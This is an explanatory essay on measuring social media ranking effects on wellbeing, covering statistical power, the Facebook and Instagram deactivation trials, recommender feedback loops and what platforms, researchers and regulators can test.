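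A trial with 1,000 people per group and a single survey would detect a real effect of 0.03 only about 10% of the time. If it measured an effect of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.09 to +0.09, which includes benefits and harms three times as large as the one it was looking for. "No significant effect" would then mean very little. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's null result on wellbeing is more informative, because its margin of error was much smaller.)

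Significant results from small trials also exaggerate small effects. With 1,000 people per group, only estimates beyond about 0.09 are significant, so a trial that detected the true effect of 0.03 would overestimate it by a factor of about three or more.

### Paying people to quit

The largest experiment on social media and mood tested the effect of leaving a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials run before the 2020 American presidential election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and one with 15,585 Instagram users. Participants normally used the platform they were tested on for at least 15 minutes a day.

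In each trial, a randomly chosen 27% of participants were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay away for the first week, so everyone knew the study was about quitting. This made it less likely that one group would report feeling better merely because the researchers seemed to expect it. Participants said before and after how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

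The table shows the estimated effect of staying away completely, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are improvements.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Quitting Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological treatments like cognitive behavioural therapy.

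The Facebook result is statistically strong. The Instagram result would be significant by itself (p = 0.016), but it no longer met the researchers' threshold after they corrected for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test, most of them political.

Here too, averages may hide larger effects in some groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over benefited more than younger ones. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they are better treated as ideas to test in another trial than as findings.

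Small trials can give unreliable estimates. Among seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, one with 140 people found an improvement of 0.47 and one with 151 people found 0.02. The weighted average of all seven was 0.11, nearly twice the Facebook estimate. Allcott and colleagues also tried non-experimental methods on their own data, such as comparing heavy users with light ones. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, which is a strong argument for randomising.

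Even this experiment had an unusual group of participants, since fewer than 1% of those invited completed it, and it took place in the unusually stressful weeks before an election. It also relied on participants' own reports of how they felt.

### Why quitting doesn't test the ranking

Someone who leaves Facebook loses its ranking, but also news from friends, local groups, adverts and notifications, so the effect of quitting doesn't show the effect of the ranking alone. Suppose quitting improves mood by 0.06. The ranking might make people feel worse by 0.10 while contact with friends makes them feel better by 0.04, in which case fixing the ranking could do more good than quitting. But the same 0.06 could come entirely from notifications that interrupt people all day, with the ranking doing no harm, in which case a better ranking would achieve nothing.

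People who quit a platform spent most of the freed time on other apps, according to phone-use data that Allcott and colleagues collected from some participants. Quitting Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Quitting Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and participants spent essentially all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore compared each platform mostly with other apps, many of which have ranked feeds of their own.

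To isolate the effect of ranking, a test must change only which items the feed shows and their order, while keeping the app, the user's friends and the notifications the same.

### When the system learns from the test

Even then, the ranking may change after the designers set it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

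Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. In the first group, late-night use was 14.75% higher that week and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

According to the researchers, the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and the reminders provided that evidence. If Ruth got a bedtime message from her favourite repair presenter and watched to the end, a system might likewise infer that she wanted more of him.

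Several results fit this account. After the boost ended, the first group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games and anime and fewer about books and cars. The biggest gains were in the kinds of content that celebrity fans had tended to receive before the campaign. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking didn't control, stayed the same. But Luo and colleagues couldn't look inside the model, and the clips may have made people keener on the app in some other way. The researchers predicted that recommendations would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates had that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

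The size of the effect is another reason to repeat the experiment. The boost changed at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, yet the estimates imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. The analysis also appears to treat each day of a person's use as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The rise in late-night use is large enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for this, but some of the smaller shifts between kinds of content may not be.

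Luo and colleagues measured use but not sleep or mood, so some of these viewers may have enjoyed themselves. But the campaign was meant to get people to bed, and a company that counted only the reminders it delivered would have considered it a success.

The same learning can distort an ordinary A/B test, because both groups usually share one model. Anything the model learns from the new feed also slightly changes the comparison group's recommendations, which shrinks the measured difference. Ruth's company could avoid this by giving each group its own copy of the model, trained only on that group's behaviour. It should also keep a small random group on the old ranking after the launch, because the model will then learn from nearly everyone's response to the new feed.

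### When a satisfaction score stops working

A prediction of satisfaction gets less trustworthy as the ranking relies on it more. Suppose each video's predicted score is its true value to Ruth plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 100 videos, that video will on average have a predicted score of 3.5 but a true value of 1.8, measured in standard deviations of true value above the average video. With 10,000 videos, the predicted score rises to 5.4 and the true value to 2.7. Ruth gets a better video, but the prediction overstates its value by 2.7 instead of 1.7, because the top score among more videos tends to include a larger error as well as a higher true value.

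New survey answers would reveal this problem, since people would rate the chosen videos lower than predicted, but they wouldn't reveal a fault in the answers themselves. If people give high marks to stirring clips that they later think were a waste of time, the system will recommend more of them and the ratings will keep rising. Creators may also learn to raise their ratings by asking for five stars at the end of their videos.

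Satisfaction ratings can rise because unhappy users have left. If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, the satisfaction rate is 80%. If 150 of the 200 dissatisfied users then delete the app, the rate rises to 94%, although nobody has become happier with it.

The company can catch these problems by watching measures that it doesn't use for ranking. Here are some invented results for a feed that starts well and then goes wrong:

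| | Before launch | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos rated "worth my time" | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Videos hidden per 1,000 views | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Evenings that users regret | 30% | 27% | 33% |
| Users who leave each month | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

In the first month, every measure improves. By the sixth, ratings have risen further, but people hide as many videos as before, regret more of their evenings and leave more often. Comparing them with the group still using the old ranking would show whether something else, such as a rival app, explains the change.

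Tracking when users hide posts or leave won't reveal harm to someone who seeks out crash-diet videos, so specialists still need to check what she sees. The question about regretted evenings will stay useful only if the company never trains the recommender on the answers. Regret also becomes a target if managers use regret scores to choose between rankings.

### What outsiders can test

Platforms are in the best position to run such tests, and *Evaluating recommender systems* concludes that a simple A/B test offers the best return on the resources it needs. User reports take few resources and are easy to compare over time, but they provide little insight. These conclusions are informed opinion, based on scores the research team assigned after interviews and a literature review. The report is mainly about exposure to illegal and harmful content. It describes effects on people's lives as arguably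 the ultimate goal, but says they are harder to trace to a recommender.

| Question | Platform | Independent researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a new account see? | Can check directly | Can open test accounts | Can open test accounts |
| What do real users see? | Has records for everyone | Need volunteers to share data | Needs legal power to obtain records |
| Does a new ranking change how people feel? | Can run an A/B test with surveys | Can re-rank volunteers' feeds through a browser extension | Needs the platform to run the test |
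| Why did a harmful post appear? | Can trace it through each stage of ranking | Can only infer the reason | Needs the platform's records and staff |

Programmed test accounts work best for the first 10 to 20 interactions. After that, the longer they run, the less they resemble people. Browser extensions let researchers study real people, but only those willing to install one, and they are expensive to build and maintain.

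Recruiting enough people is another obstacle. In an earlier study, some of the same economists used adverts to find people willing to quit Facebook. The adverts reached 1.9 million users but yielded 2,897 participants, too few for a simple comparison to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably. The 2020 trials got nearly seven times as many people on Facebook alone because Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds. Meta also shared internal data and agreed that it could not block publication. It did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. This is about the best access outside researchers get, but it depends on a company agreeing to it.

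Researchers without that access can simulate a change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used retweets, which don't measure how people feel, to estimate what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user, although they rose in a third of the simulated runs. A seven-week experiment on X had found only a mild, statistically insignificant effect on engagement. The simulation also suggested that debate would become less divided into camps, an effect that may appear only when a whole network changes at once.

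A company can also hire an auditor, as TikTok hired Oracle. The auditor can in principle see everything the company sees, but contracts and privacy rules may limit its access, and the results may stay secret. The Digital Services Act requires some platforms to pay for audits of whether they comply with it. An auditor could check whether a company chose its outcome measure before the test, examined the results for vulnerable groups and kept some users on the old ranking for comparison.

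Regulators could go further and require companies to register wellbeing tests before running them and to publish every result. Companies could then no longer report only the rankings that both pleased users and increased use. But some might stop asking about wellbeing at all, so the rule would work better if companies were also required to run the tests.
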